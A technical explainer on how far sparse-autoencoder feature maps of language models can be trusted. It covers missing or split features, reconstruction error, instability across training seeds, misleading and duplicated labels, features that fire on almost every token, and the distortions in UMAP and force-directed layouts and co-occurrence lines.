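In absorption, a general feature exists but fails to activate on some instances of its concept. In feature splitting, there may be no general feature, only several narrower ones. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their 1-million-feature dictionary, two in the 4-million one and 11 in the 34-million one. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a dictionary with separate features for commas and question marks but none for punctuation in general. Someone who searched its labels for "punctuation" might find nothing, even though the comma and question mark features were lit.

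Chanin and colleagues don't see splitting as a serious problem in itself, because the parts are usually easy to find. In layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B, for example, one feature fires on tokens beginning with a lowercase "l" and another on those beginning with a capital "L". Together they detect the letter much better than either alone. A user who checks only one would wrongly conclude that half the cases are missing.

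The dictionary may also have no feature for the concept, even a narrow one. Templeton and colleagues tested this in 2024 with families of related concepts, such as London's boroughs. They ran a short text naming each concept through Claude 3 Sonnet, took the five strongest features on the last token and had the model label them. A person judged whether any label specifically named the concept. Sonnet could list all the boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

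The true figure may be somewhat higher, since the test would miss a borough whose feature ranked sixth or had a bad label. The result is still good evidence that a model can contain information about something for which the dictionary has no feature.

Whether a concept gets a feature depends largely on how common it is. Templeton and colleagues compared chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and found that a concept had about an even chance of getting its own feature when its frequency in the training text was roughly one divided by the number of live features. The largest dictionary had about 12 million live features, so the threshold was around one mention in 12 million tokens. They estimate that a dictionary would need about a billion live features to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

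A concept without its own feature can still be present as a combination of other features. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City: the features "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to identify it. A map would show two lit points, neither labelled "New York City".

Gaps are likely in specialised text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares the general-purpose Gemma Scope dictionaries with ones trained on clinical text. On clinical text, the general dictionaries missed more structure that an SAE could in principle have learned. An unlit point on a general-purpose map would therefore be weaker evidence that a concept is absent from a patient's notes than from a news article.

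### Information in the reconstruction error

The map doesn't show anything the SAE fails to reconstruct. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined this reconstruction error in hundreds of SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. A simple linear function of the activation vector predicted about half of the error, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% between SAEs, so the error isn't just random noise. Engels and colleagues suggest that the predictable part includes features the SAEs had not yet learned.

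Larger dictionaries had smaller errors, but the passages they reconstructed worst were mostly the same as for smaller ones. Switching to a larger dictionary therefore won't reliably fix a passage that the current one reconstructs poorly. The part of the error that the formula couldn't predict also stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew, at least in the middle layers and with a similar number of active features. Some of what the model represents may not be a sum of a few fixed directions.

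The usual measure of reconstruction can make the error look much smaller than it is. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction can account for nearly all the variance in a model's activation vectors, because a few entries take on enormous values. An SAE that rebuilds this direction well gets an excellent score whatever else it misses. If the direction holds a share w of the variance, then:

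share missed in all other directions ≈ overall share missed / (1 − w)

In Qwen-2.5-7B, a single dominant direction held about 99.9% of the variance (w). The SAE accounted for 99.96% of the overall variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. The size of this gap varies a lot between dictionaries. In Gemma Scope 2, the share of variance missed outside the dominant direction was about twice the share missed overall, and rescaling the vectors before training greatly reduces the gap in some other public dictionaries. A high reconstruction score is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary covers a particular concept, unless the score leaves out the dominant direction.

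### Another layer, another token or a hidden point

The concept may also be represented somewhere the display doesn't cover. In Chanin and colleagues' spelling test, Gemma 2 2B had to name the first letter of a word earlier in the prompt. Up to about layer 17, the letter information that affected the answer was at that word. After that, the model had copied it to the last token of the prompt, so changing the features at the word had little effect. A display that covers only the last token, as AXON's does at the start, could fail to show the letter in an early layer but show it in a later one.

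Finally, the display's cutoffs or filters may be hiding an active feature. Users can check by looking up the feature's activation directly. If it is above zero, the display hid the feature. If it is zero, the encoder's raw score shows whether the feature narrowly missed the threshold or fell far below it.

For testing whether a concept is absent, a linear probe is usually better than a single feature. In Chanin and colleagues' tests, no SAE's first-letter features performed as well as the probes. However, a probe needs labelled examples, so it can only test for a concept that someone has already thought to look for.

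### Would another dictionary light up different features?

Training an SAE starts from random numbers determined by a setting called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their seed. They counted a feature as shared if its reading and writing directions both matched the same feature in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, which allows the directions to be about 45 degrees apart. Even so, two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features.

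For a smaller model, Pythia 160M, the figure was 42%. Across nine seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's features appeared in none of the other eight dictionaries. Many of these features had good labels. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87. Its closest counterpart in a second dictionary fired on short groups of characters inside longer words. Someone using the second dictionary might see no sign that the model distinguishes such citations.

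In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and got a more reassuring result. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other runs, and most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. The unstable features fired less often, mattered less for the model's predictions and tended to respond to word fragments or punctuation. As a group, they covered much the same region of the model's internal space in every run. An SAE trained with another seed would often divide the same information differently, so its map could have different points lit even when the model represents the same things.

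Peng and colleagues argue that dictionaries converge on a common set of features as they grow. They assume that every vector is a sum of a few features from one fixed set, and prove that under certain conditions larger dictionaries recover more of that set, starting with the most common features. To test this, they trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary.

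| Comparison | Share of features with a match |
|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose: Llama 3 8B, 131,000 features, different seeds | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose: Pythia 160M, 32,000 features, different seeds | 42% |
| Delisle and Tan: ten language models, different seeds | 44–68% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues: GPT-2, 16,000 features, different seeds | 75% |
| Peng and colleagues: embedding models, 4,096 features against all larger sizes | 69–73% |
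| Peng and colleagues: embedding models, 16,000 features, different training text | 26–59% |

These results conflict less than they seem to. Peng and colleagues' 70% comes from checking whether the features of a small dictionary, which are mostly common ones, reappear in larger dictionaries, which offer many more possible matches. Paulo and Belrose's 30% covers all the features of a large dictionary, including many rare ones, and they found that smaller dictionaries overlapped more. A user can reasonably expect another dictionary to have a feature for a common concept, but has much less reason to expect one for a rare concept.

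The highest-ranked features are an important exception. When Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much removing each one hurt the model's predictions, an average of about 47 of the top 50 in the worst-affected models had no match in another run. Across the whole dictionary, more important features were slightly more likely to recur, which fits better with what Gerasimov and colleagues found. The mismatch at the top comes from the dominant direction, which each SAE rebuilds from a different handful of features. When Delisle and Tan removed that direction before training, the share of the top 50 that recurred in the affected models rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

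Agreement across seeds also depends on the training method. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK ones did, and so did Delisle and Tan. Choi and colleagues improved agreement by replacing the encoder with a separate search for the best activations on each vector. This made the learned directions 17.6% more consistent than the average of six standard methods, and the activations 35.9% more consistent.

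Peng and colleagues' findings may apply only partly to feature maps. Their models represent a whole text as one vector for search and comparison. Most feature maps are built from the residual stream, which has a vector for every token and also carries the information the model needs to predict the next token. The residual stream can have the dominant directions that disrupted Delisle and Tan's dictionaries. The persistent error that Engels and colleagues found also fits poorly with the assumption that a few features add up to the whole vector. Peng and colleagues describe residual streams as a natural next test.

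## Why do several lit features share a label, and why do some light up on every text?

A prompt about coffee can light up several points whose labels mention coffee, along with one labelled as being about climate change. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) give reasons to doubt that the coffee points are separate signs of the same topic, or that the climate point shows a surprising association inside the model. They tried to reproduce Anthropic's 2024 results on an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, using the Llama Scope dictionaries for its residual stream. Each of the 32 layers has its own dictionary of 32,768 features, for a total of about a million. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the labels.

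### Coffee, coffins and cameras

Much of what Anthropic had reported held up. A feature in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" fired on "coffee" and "espresso" in an English passage and on the matching words in German and Japanese translations, but it did not fire on "portafilter", "ristretto" or "crema". The researchers also wrote 16 sentences in four grades of relevance to coffee, from quantum physics to cappuccino, and the feature's activation rose with each grade. When they increased the feature's activation, the drink the model named as its favourite changed from a margarita to coffee. Features labelled as regret and mourning, phrases such as "would have", and lists also behaved much as their labels suggest.

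Other features fired on text that their labels didn't describe. One labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" fired on the word "exposure" in any context, including a sentence about a photographer's camera settings. Another, labelled as being about Morocco, also fired on "morsel" and "morals".

Over 150 features across the 32 layers have labels that mention coffee. Three of them, in layers 6, 19 and 29, have the same label, "references to coffee". The features in layers 6 and 19 fire on and around coffee terms. The one in layer 29 fires on the token "coff", which appears in "coffin" and "coffeeshop" but not in "coffee", because "coffee" is a token of its own. A map of layer 29 could therefore show "references to coffee" as active on a text that mentions a coffin but not on one that mentions coffee. An explainer can identify this pattern, since a feature in layer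 1 has the label "words and phrases related to coffee and coffins".

The full list has more repeats than these three. "References to coffee and coffee-related establishments" appears four times, in layers 16, 28, 29 and 31. No coffee label appears twice in the same layer, so a map of one dictionary would show near-duplicates rather than exact ones.

Layer 18 has five coffee features. To see whether the labels distinguish them, Ronge and colleagues chose 10 words or phrases to fit each label, such as "Pinot Noir" for the one about wine and coffee and "Latte art" for the one about cafes. They then measured how strongly all five features fired on each set, after rescaling the activations to make them comparable.

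| Terms chosen to fit the label | Score of the feature with that label | Highest score, and which feature had it |
|---|---|---|
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | 0.48 | 3.38, coffee-related experiences |
| Coffee and related terms | 2.02 | 2.02, the same feature |
| Coffee-related experiences | 0.86 | 1.81, cafes and coffee culture |
| Cafes and coffee culture | 4.18 | 4.18, the same feature |
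| Coffee and its cultural significance | 1.09 | 4.16, coffee and related terms |

Only two of the five sets activated their intended feature most, and matching sets to features at random would get one right on average. The test is rough, though, because some of the phrases are odd ("Espresso diplomacy") and the model saw them without any surrounding text. That probably put the drinks feature at a disadvantage, since in another test it fired after "cup of" or "drank", even when the drink was poison, but not on the word "coffee" alone. The five features differ in ways their labels leave out, so someone choosing between them would learn more from the passages that activate each one.

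Ronge and colleagues write that they lacked the resources to be exhaustive or even representative, and that they picked examples to warn against generalising from published successes. Their study shows that misleading labels are easy to find in these dictionaries, but it doesn't estimate how many there are.

### How far a label narrows the choice

A collision occurs when several features have the same label. It is the reverse of polysemanticity, in which one feature has several meanings, and it can occur even if every label is accurate. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) is the best source for a count of collisions.

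McCann measures collisions in bits. Picking out one feature from N equally likely ones takes log₂ N bits, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed. If nₐ features share the label a, someone who has read that label still needs log₂ nₐ bits to tell which feature it is. The information that the labels supply, on average, is:

resolution = log₂ N − Σ (nₐ / N) log₂ nₐ

Suppose four of eight features share a label and the other four each have their own. Identifying a feature takes 3 bits. After reading the label, a reader needs 2 more bits half the time and none otherwise, or 1 bit on average. The labels therefore supply 2 of the 3 bits.

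McCann applied this to 722 features from Gemma 2 2B and the small model Pythia 70M. An expert had labelled the features by hand for an earlier project, using only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features. Identifying one feature out of 722 takes 9.50 bits, and the labels supplied 6.65. The missing 2.85 bits amount to a choice among about seven features.

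The annotator's notes are often more detailed than the labels. Notes beside the "plural nouns" features mention algebra, scientific text, multiple languages, or a tendency to predict "are" and "were". A display that shows only the labels would hide these differences.

The 82.1% figure is unlikely to hold for a whole dictionary. Nearly all of the most common labels in this collection concern singular and plural forms, a narrow area where features can be expected to share labels. Many of the repeats would never appear on a single map, because 60 of the 106 repeated labels belong to features in more than one layer. The other 46 each occur in only one layer. For example, 10 features at a single point in one model are labelled "she" and nine are labelled "he".

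McCann expects features to share machine-written labels at least as often but did not test this. Counting exact matches may not be the right test, because it treats "references to coffee and related terms" and "mentions of coffee and related terms" in the coffee list as different labels, although they mean the same thing.

The usual label scores can't reveal a collision. Two features that fire on the same texts and have the same label will get the same detection score, and it may be a very good one. McCann suggests two remedies:

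- Divide the detection score by the number of features that share the label, so that "plural nouns" would lose 99% of its score. This costs nothing, but changing a single word in a label would avoid the penalty.
- Test the label against the feature's closest rivals. The software finds, say, the eight features whose firings overlap most with those of the feature in question. For each rival, it collects pairs of texts, one that activates only the feature and one that activates only the rival. A judge model rates how well the label fits each text, and the score is the share of pairs in which the feature's own text gets the higher rating. A score of 0.5 means that the label can't separate the feature from its rivals.

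The comparison with rivals is much more convincing than a detection score, but it costs about 32 times as much per feature. McCann hasn't yet run it on any labels.

Some features share a label because a broad feature can split into narrower ones, and a label of three or four words may fit them all. If five coffee points light up together, they may be parts of one representation, so they shouldn't count as five independent pieces of evidence that the model is representing coffee.

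### Features that fire on almost every token

Ronge and colleagues list six features that fire on more than 90% of tokens. One in layer 15, labelled "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts", fires on 96.67%. Two others have labels about financial regulation (96.55%) and about accountability and oversight in institutions (93.88%).

These labels may still fit the top examples. In a sample the size of Neuronpedia's, 20 examples would cover about 0.0007% of the climate feature's firings. Those 20 passages may well have been about climate change, but the label would be misleading on nearly every token where the feature fires.

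Researchers used to disagree about whether features that fire this often were faults in the SAE or signals in the language model. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports a test on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. The researchers removed the directions covered by all features that fired on more than 10% of tokens from the model's activation vectors, then trained a new SAE on what was left. If training produced such features by accident, new ones should have appeared, but hardly any did. When the researchers instead removed the directions of an equal number of less active features, the frequent ones came back. The result was the same for dictionaries of two sizes, which is good evidence that the signals come from the language model.

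Many of these features come in opposite pairs. Most that fire on more than 30% of tokens have a partner whose encoder and decoder directions are both nearly the reverse of their own. An SAE's activations can't be negative, so a quantity that can be positive or negative needs two features, one for each sign. On a map, the two points would light up alternately.

Gao and colleagues had noticed similar pairs in GPT-2 small in 2024 and suspected they were a sign of failed training, with one feature cancelling the other's false firings. The retraining test makes that less likely as a general explanation, though it could still be right for some pairs.

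The researchers behind the retraining test sorted the frequent features in Gemma 2 2B by what they seem to track:

| What the feature tracks | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Distance from the start of the sentence or paragraph | Mostly before layer 10 |
| Distance from the start of the text | Throughout the model |
| Whether the token is a "meaningful" word (a noun, verb, adjective or adverb) | Early layers |
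| Which of a passage's main ideas is current | Middle layers |
| How uncertain the model is about the next token | Near the output |
| The first letter of the next token | The last layer |
| The direction in which the activation vectors vary most | Many layers |

Gao and colleagues also found features that track position in GPT-2 small. In every dictionary they examined for layer 8, the most frequent feature was stronger later in a text and fired on about 40% of tokens. The second most frequent was stronger towards the beginning and fired on about 35%. It makes sense for a model to track position constantly, since a full stop is much more likely after 20 words than after two.

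The features that track the current idea are a problem for any map with fixed labels. In one text, a pair in layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another, healthcare from a press conference. When the researchers turned up one feature or the other, a judge model could nearly always tell which of the two the output matched when it compared the output with passages from the same text. Only 4% of its verdicts were "unclear", compared with 71% when the passages came from other texts. This suggests that the features take on a new meaning in each text, in which case no single label can be right.

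More than half of the frequent features remain unexplained, and the researchers suspect that some are noisy mixtures of rarer ones. Most of their analysis covers a single model. Llama's climate feature may carry a real signal too, but nobody seems to have identified it.

### Features that fire hardest at the start of a text

Llama's software puts a special marker at the beginning of every text. Ronge and colleagues found features that fire far more strongly on this marker than on any ordinary token. A feature labelled "monetary values and financial information" reached an activation of 156 there, and one labelled as about weight loss and body shaping reached 100.5. In layer 1, a feature for the word "this" reached 245.

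These firings contain no information about the prompt. Llama, like GPT-2, processes text from left to right, so the activation vector at the marker is always the same and the same features fire on it. A display that ranks features by their highest activation anywhere in the text without excluding the marker would put the weight loss feature near the top for every prompt.

According to He and colleagues, who made Llama Scope, the training texts included the marker, but the SAEs were not trained on its activation vectors. The SAEs never had to learn to represent those vectors, so strong firing on the marker is more likely to be a side effect of applying the SAEs to an unfamiliar vector. Ronge and colleagues instead consider some firing there natural, because every training text included the marker.

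The vector is also unusual in itself. It contains massive activations, the enormous entries that make one direction dominate the variance. Early layers produce them, and they draw the model's attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens, towards the tokens where they occur. The length of the vector matters because a feature's score is a dot product. If a reading direction has length 1 and the offset is zero, the score is the length of the activation vector times the cosine of the angle between the two. With invented numbers:

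- An ordinary vector of length 20 that matches the feature well (cosine 0.5) scores 10.
- A vector of length 1,000 that hardly matches it (cosine 0.1) scores 100.

Delisle and Tan tested Qwen Scope, a dictionary with a similar gap, whose makers had filtered extremely long vectors out of its training data. When the test included those vectors, the reconstruction error at layer 7 was slightly larger than the total variance, so the dictionary did worse than guessing the average vector every time. Leaving out the longest 0.8% of vectors reduced the error to 24%.

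Hiding the start marker is therefore a sensible default, and Lin's search by token allows it, but the benefit varies by model. The table shows the share of variance in the activation vectors that lies along the dominant direction.

| Model | All tokens | Without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, run without the start marker | 98% | 91% |
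| Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 92% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

In GPT-2 and Llama, nearly all of the effect comes from the first token. In Pythia and Qwen, later tokens also have massive activations, so hiding the first token changes little. Llama behaves like Pythia and Qwen when it runs without its marker, so a developer who leaves the marker out to avoid the problem would only make it harder to filter.

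At tokens with massive activations, almost all the features in a display may be helping to reconstruct one very large quantity. Delisle and Tan trained dictionaries that allow 64 active features per token. In GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 features active on such tokens pointed partly along the dominant direction, leaving little capacity to represent the content of the text.

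The labels of the top-ranked features can also be inaccurate. For the 100 most important features in Pythia-1.4B, labels written by a Qwen model scored 0.55 at predicting where the features fire, where 0.5 is chance. After Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training the autoencoder, the labels of the new top 100 scored 0.73. The gain was smaller when a different model wrote the labels, and removing the direction lowered scores for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

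Delisle and Tan also tried a filter that works on an existing dictionary without retraining. It leaves out every feature whose writing direction has a cosine of at least about 0.1 with the dominant direction. This removed only 0.7% to 4% of the live features, and between 77.5% and 96% of the 50 most important features that remained recurred in other training runs. A display could use the same filter, although it would also hide any meaningful feature that meets that threshold.

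### Which feature should rank first?

Suppose that one feature fires on 97% of tokens and another on 0.05%. On a particular token, the frequent feature has an activation of 12 and the rare one an activation of 3. A display that ranks by activation puts the frequent feature first, but a reader learns almost nothing from seeing it lit. One way to measure this is surprise:

surprise = −log₂(activation density)

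A coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit. The frequent feature's firing has 0.04 bits and the rare one's has about 11.

The display can correct the ranking by dividing each activation by the highest recorded for that feature, or by multiplying the activation by the surprise. The table compares both corrections on four invented features, including the two above.

| Feature | Density | Activation | Highest on record | Share of highest | Surprise (bits) | Activation × surprise |
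|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost always on | 97% | 12 | 20 | 60% | 0.04 | 0.5 |
| Rare topic | 0.05% | 3 | 4 | 75% | 11.0 | 33 |
| Peaks on the start marker | 1% | 8 | 200 | 4% | 6.6 | 53 |
| Rare and weak | 0.001% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 83% | 16.6 | 8 |

Each ranking method puts a different feature first. Ranking by raw activation favours the feature that is almost always on. Neuronpedia's other default, which ranks a feature by the number of tokens it activates on, would do the same.

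Dividing by the highest activation moves the rare topic above the frequent feature, but it puts the rare and weak feature first, even though that feature contributes very little to the reconstructed vector. It also nearly hides the feature that peaks on the start marker. If that feature never exceeds 10 on ordinary text, an activation of 8 is high, but the display shows it as 4% because it divides by the peak on the start marker, which is unrelated to the prompt. Excluding the marker when recording the highest activation would raise this to 80%.

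Weighting by surprise has the opposite weakness, because it keeps the frequent feature at the bottom even at its peak (20 × 0.04 is still less than 1). If Llama's climate feature does peak on passages about climate change, this ranking would hide it where its label is right. It would also hide position, uncertainty and other signals that a model tracks continuously, which matter if the question is how the model works rather than what the text is about. A density cutoff removes such features altogether.

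A better version would measure how rarely the feature fires at least this strongly. If the frequent feature reaches 12 on half of all tokens, an activation of 12 has a surprise of 1 bit. If it reaches 19 on one token in 1,000, an activation of 19 has a surprise of about 10 bits. The display would need each feature's full distribution of activations, not just its density and maximum.

Rarity also depends on the text sample. A feature for closing brackets may be rare in a sample of news articles but fire on every line of a program. A display that used densities from the news sample would mark dozens of routine features as unusual whenever someone entered code.

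Changing the ranking doesn't correct a bad label and can make it more prominent. The "coff" feature in layer 29, labeled "references to coffee", is probably rare, so weighting by surprise would move that label up the list for a text about a funeral.

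## Do positions and connecting lines on a feature map mean anything?

Neighbouring points on a feature map look related, and a line between them makes the relation look stronger. Whether they are related, and how, depends on what the software used to arrange the points. A layout can encode three different things:

- how similar the features' directions are, usually measured by the cosine of the angle between them
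- how similar the texts of their labels are
- how often the features fire together

Anthropic's maps from 2023 and 2024 position features by their directions, while Concept Explorer, a tool from 2026, positions them by their labels. AXON positions features by which ones fire together. It draws lines between features active on the same token, and these lines pull the points into place.

Two maps of the same dictionary can therefore disagree without either being wrong. Features for Monday and Tuesday would probably have similar directions and labels, but they would hardly ever fire on the same token. As *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) points out, a dictionary can tolerate closely aligned features as long as they don't fire on the same input. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) makes a similar argument about families of features, whose specific members each fire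 with a general one but rarely with each other. Conversely, features for France and for capital cities may often fire together even if their directions have little in common.

Labels are the least reliable basis for a layout. The Llama feature that fires on "coff" in "coffin" has the label "references to coffee", so a map based on label text would place it among the features for coffee. Relabeling the features would also move their points, even if the model and the dictionary stayed the same.

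Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026), in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, instead group features by comparing graphs of the tokens that often appear together near each feature's strong activations. This reveals some relations that directions and token counts miss. But simple token counts produced purer groups overall, scoring 0.854 against 0.760, so the graphs are better used alongside token counts than in place of them.

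### How UMAP places the points

UMAP, the usual method for scatter maps, works in three steps:

1. It finds each feature's k nearest neighbours in the full space, which has hundreds or thousands of dimensions.
2. It gives each neighbour a weight between 0 and 1, which is higher for closer neighbours.
3. It gives every feature a starting position on the plane, then repeatedly pulls neighbours together and pushes each feature away from others picked at random. The moves shrink until the layout settles.

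The formula for the weights in step 2 is:

w = exp(−(d − ρ) / σ)

Here d is the distance to the neighbour and ρ is the distance to the nearest neighbour, which always gets a weight of 1. UMAP sets σ separately for each feature so that the feature's weights add up to log₂ k.

This removes most of the information about density. For example, one feature's three nearest neighbours might be at distances of 1, 2 and 3, and another's at 10, 20 and 30. With k = 3, the weights must add up to about 1.58, and both features get weights of 1, 0.41 and 0.17. Step 3 then treats the two neighbourhoods alike, although one is ten times as spread out.

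Sankaran, Zhang and Meilă (2026), in *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings*, generated two clusters of 500 points, one with ten times the spread of the other, and UMAP drew them with similar sizes and densities. A tight group on a feature map is therefore poor evidence that its features are nearly identical. The size of a group depends more on how many points it contains, so a large coffee region could simply mean that the dictionary has split coffee into many features.

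The gaps between groups are no more reliable, because UMAP keeps only the distances to near neighbours. In *Understanding UMAP*, Coenen and Pearce of Google's PAIR group write that these gaps are likely to be meaningless, although UMAP preserves the rough arrangement of groups better than t-SNE, an older method. They also warn that random noise can look like clusters, especially when the number of neighbours (k) is small, and that two runs with the same settings can give different results. They recommend drawing the map several times with different settings. A group that appears only once is probably an accident of the layout.

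### How many neighbours are real?

Some of the best measurements of how well such maps preserve neighbours come from biology, where researchers use UMAP to map cells by gene activity. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the original data with its 30 nearest on the map. The average Jaccard distance between the two sets, which is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they share no cells, was consistently above 0.7. This means that, on average, fewer than 14 of the 30 neighbours were the same.

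They also picked out small groups of cells that were all equally close together and others that were all equally far apart, and the two kinds of group looked the same on the map. They concluded that such maps are counterproductive for exploring data, and argued that UMAP was no more faithful than a map that forced the cells into the shape of an elephant.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant result but objected that it concerned only distances. They also examined each cell's 10 nearest neighbours on the map. Fewer than 40% of these were among the cell's 10 nearest in the original data, but more than 90% were cells of the same type, compared with fewer than 62% on the elephant map. They agree that the maps distort distances, but recommend them for forming hypotheses, which researchers should then check in the original data.

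Their argument is convincing for browsing. If feature maps behave similarly, a reader can put some trust in the general theme of a region, but much less in which point is closest. However, 90% could be too optimistic for a feature map, because cells fall into fairly distinct types and features may not. The cosine between two features' directions is a more reliable measure of their closeness than their positions on the map.

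### Layouts that depend on the order of arrival

AXON uses a force-directed layout, in which each line acts like a spring between two nodes and all the nodes repel each other. It relies on *3D Force-Directed Graph*, a library that can use either of two physics engines. One is a three-dimensional version of the engine in D3, a library for drawing charts.

According to D3's *Force simulations*, the engine moves the nodes a little at a time and gradually "cools", stopping by default after 300 steps. If it cools too fast, the nodes can get stuck in an arrangement that no small move improves, even though a better one exists. Nodes without a position start in a spiral, in the order the program lists them.

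The order matters even more when the graph grows, because the nodes already there affect where new ones go. The same features and lines can therefore end up in different places. A text about France and then football could produce a different layout from one about football and then France, even if both activated the same features.

If two groups of nodes have no line between them, the gap depends only on the repulsion and any force that holds the graph together, not on how different the groups are. A feature that fires on almost every token has lines to every group and pulls them all towards itself. With 15 features per token, it accounts for 14 of the 105 lines that AXON can draw for each token.

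### When does a line mean more than chance?

AXON draws a line as soon as two features fire on the same token once. The 40 tokens in its sample request can therefore produce up to 4,200 lines, or somewhat fewer if some pairs meet more than once. Many of these meetings would happen even if the features had nothing to do with each other. If two features fire independently on shares p₁ and p₂ of N tokens, then:

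expected meetings = N × p₁ × p₂

In a million tokens, two features that each fire on 20% of tokens would both fire on 40,000 of the same tokens by chance, while two that each fire on 0.1% would both fire on just one. Ten co-occurrences of the rare pair are therefore more informative than 40,000 of the frequent pair.

The simplest correction is to divide the actual number of meetings by the expected number. This ratio is called lift, and a value of 1 means that the features meet exactly as often as chance predicts. Another measure is the phi coefficient:

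φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

Here a is the number of tokens on which both features fire, b is the number on which only the first fires, c is the number on which only the second fires, and d is the number on which neither fires. Phi is 0 if the two features fire together as often as expected by chance, and 1 if they always fire together. The table compares both measures with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens on which both features fire divided by the number on which at least one does.

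| Each feature fires on | Meetings in a million tokens | Expected | Lift | Phi | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of tokens | 40,000 | 40,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 20% of tokens | 60,000 | 40,000 | 1.5 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 0.1% of tokens | 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| 0.1% of tokens | 500 | 1 | 500 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Jaccard similarity does not correct for chance, so it ranks the unrelated frequent pair above the rare pair that fires together ten times. Lift and phi both correct for chance. Lift measures how much more often a pair fires together than expected by chance, while phi measures how nearly the two features fire on the same tokens. The rare pair with ten co-occurrences has a high lift but a very low phi, because each feature fires without the other on 99% of its tokens.

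Phi and lift both need a minimum number of firings. Two features that each fired only once in a million tokens, on the same token, would have a phi of 1 and a lift of a million. The large number of pairs also produces coincidences. If two features each fire on 0.1% of a million tokens, the probability that they fire together at least ten times by chance is about one in nine million. But AXON's dictionary has about 302 million pairs, so if all its features were that rare, about 34 pairs would reach ten by chance.

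The unit of text used to count co-occurrence also matters. In blocks of 256 tokens, a feature that fires on a random 0.1% of tokens would appear in about 23% of the blocks. Two such features would share about 200 of the 3,906 blocks in a million tokens, although they would fire together on only about one token. Larger units can reveal that Monday and Tuesday are related, but they also require a higher baseline for chance co-occurrence.

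Some researchers build these corrections into their graphs. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* adjusts its co-occurrence counts for how often each feature fires and keeps only the pairs above a threshold. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) first removes features that don't belong to the subject under study. It then counts how often the remaining features appear together in the same sentence, paragraph, subchapter or chapter of a textbook, and keeps only each feature's strongest connections. A line in either graph is much better evidence of a relation than a line in AXON, but it may still reflect a shared topic. Two features that fire only in computer code will appear together more often than chance predicts for text in general, even if they have nothing else in common.

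### Evidence that features form groups

Features may still have real structure even when a map distorts their positions and draws accidental lines between them. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) tested whether features that fire together also have similar directions. They ran 50,000 documents through Gemma 2 2B and recorded which of the roughly 16,000 features in a layer 12 dictionary fired in the same block of 256 tokens. They then used only this record to sort the features into groups, which they call lobes.

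With two lobes, one fired mainly on code and mathematics and the other on ordinary English. With three, the English lobe split roughly into one for dialogue and short messages and one for scientific papers.

To check the lobes against the features' directions, the researchers grouped the features again by direction alone. The agreement between the two groupings was 954 standard deviations above what they got after shuffling the labels of one grouping. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction, and it did 74 standard deviations better than with random directions. Of the five measures of firing together that they tried, the phi coefficient gave the best match between lobes and directions.

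This is very strong evidence that the relation is real, but the number of standard deviations doesn't show how strong the relation is, because with thousands of features even a weak one would be highly significant. The result also concerns large groups in the full space, so it doesn't show that two features next to each other on a flat map fire together. However, Li and colleagues found that features with similar directions tend to have a higher phi than random pairs, though the difference was smaller in layer 0 than in layer 12.

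The researchers had less success with finer patterns. If directions encoded relations consistently, the step from Austria to Vienna would be parallel to the step from Switzerland to Bern. A first search for such patterns among SAE features found mostly noise. In the model's own activation vectors, the patterns became much clearer after the researchers removed irrelevant directions, such as one for word length. Two parallel steps on a feature map may not represent the same relation.

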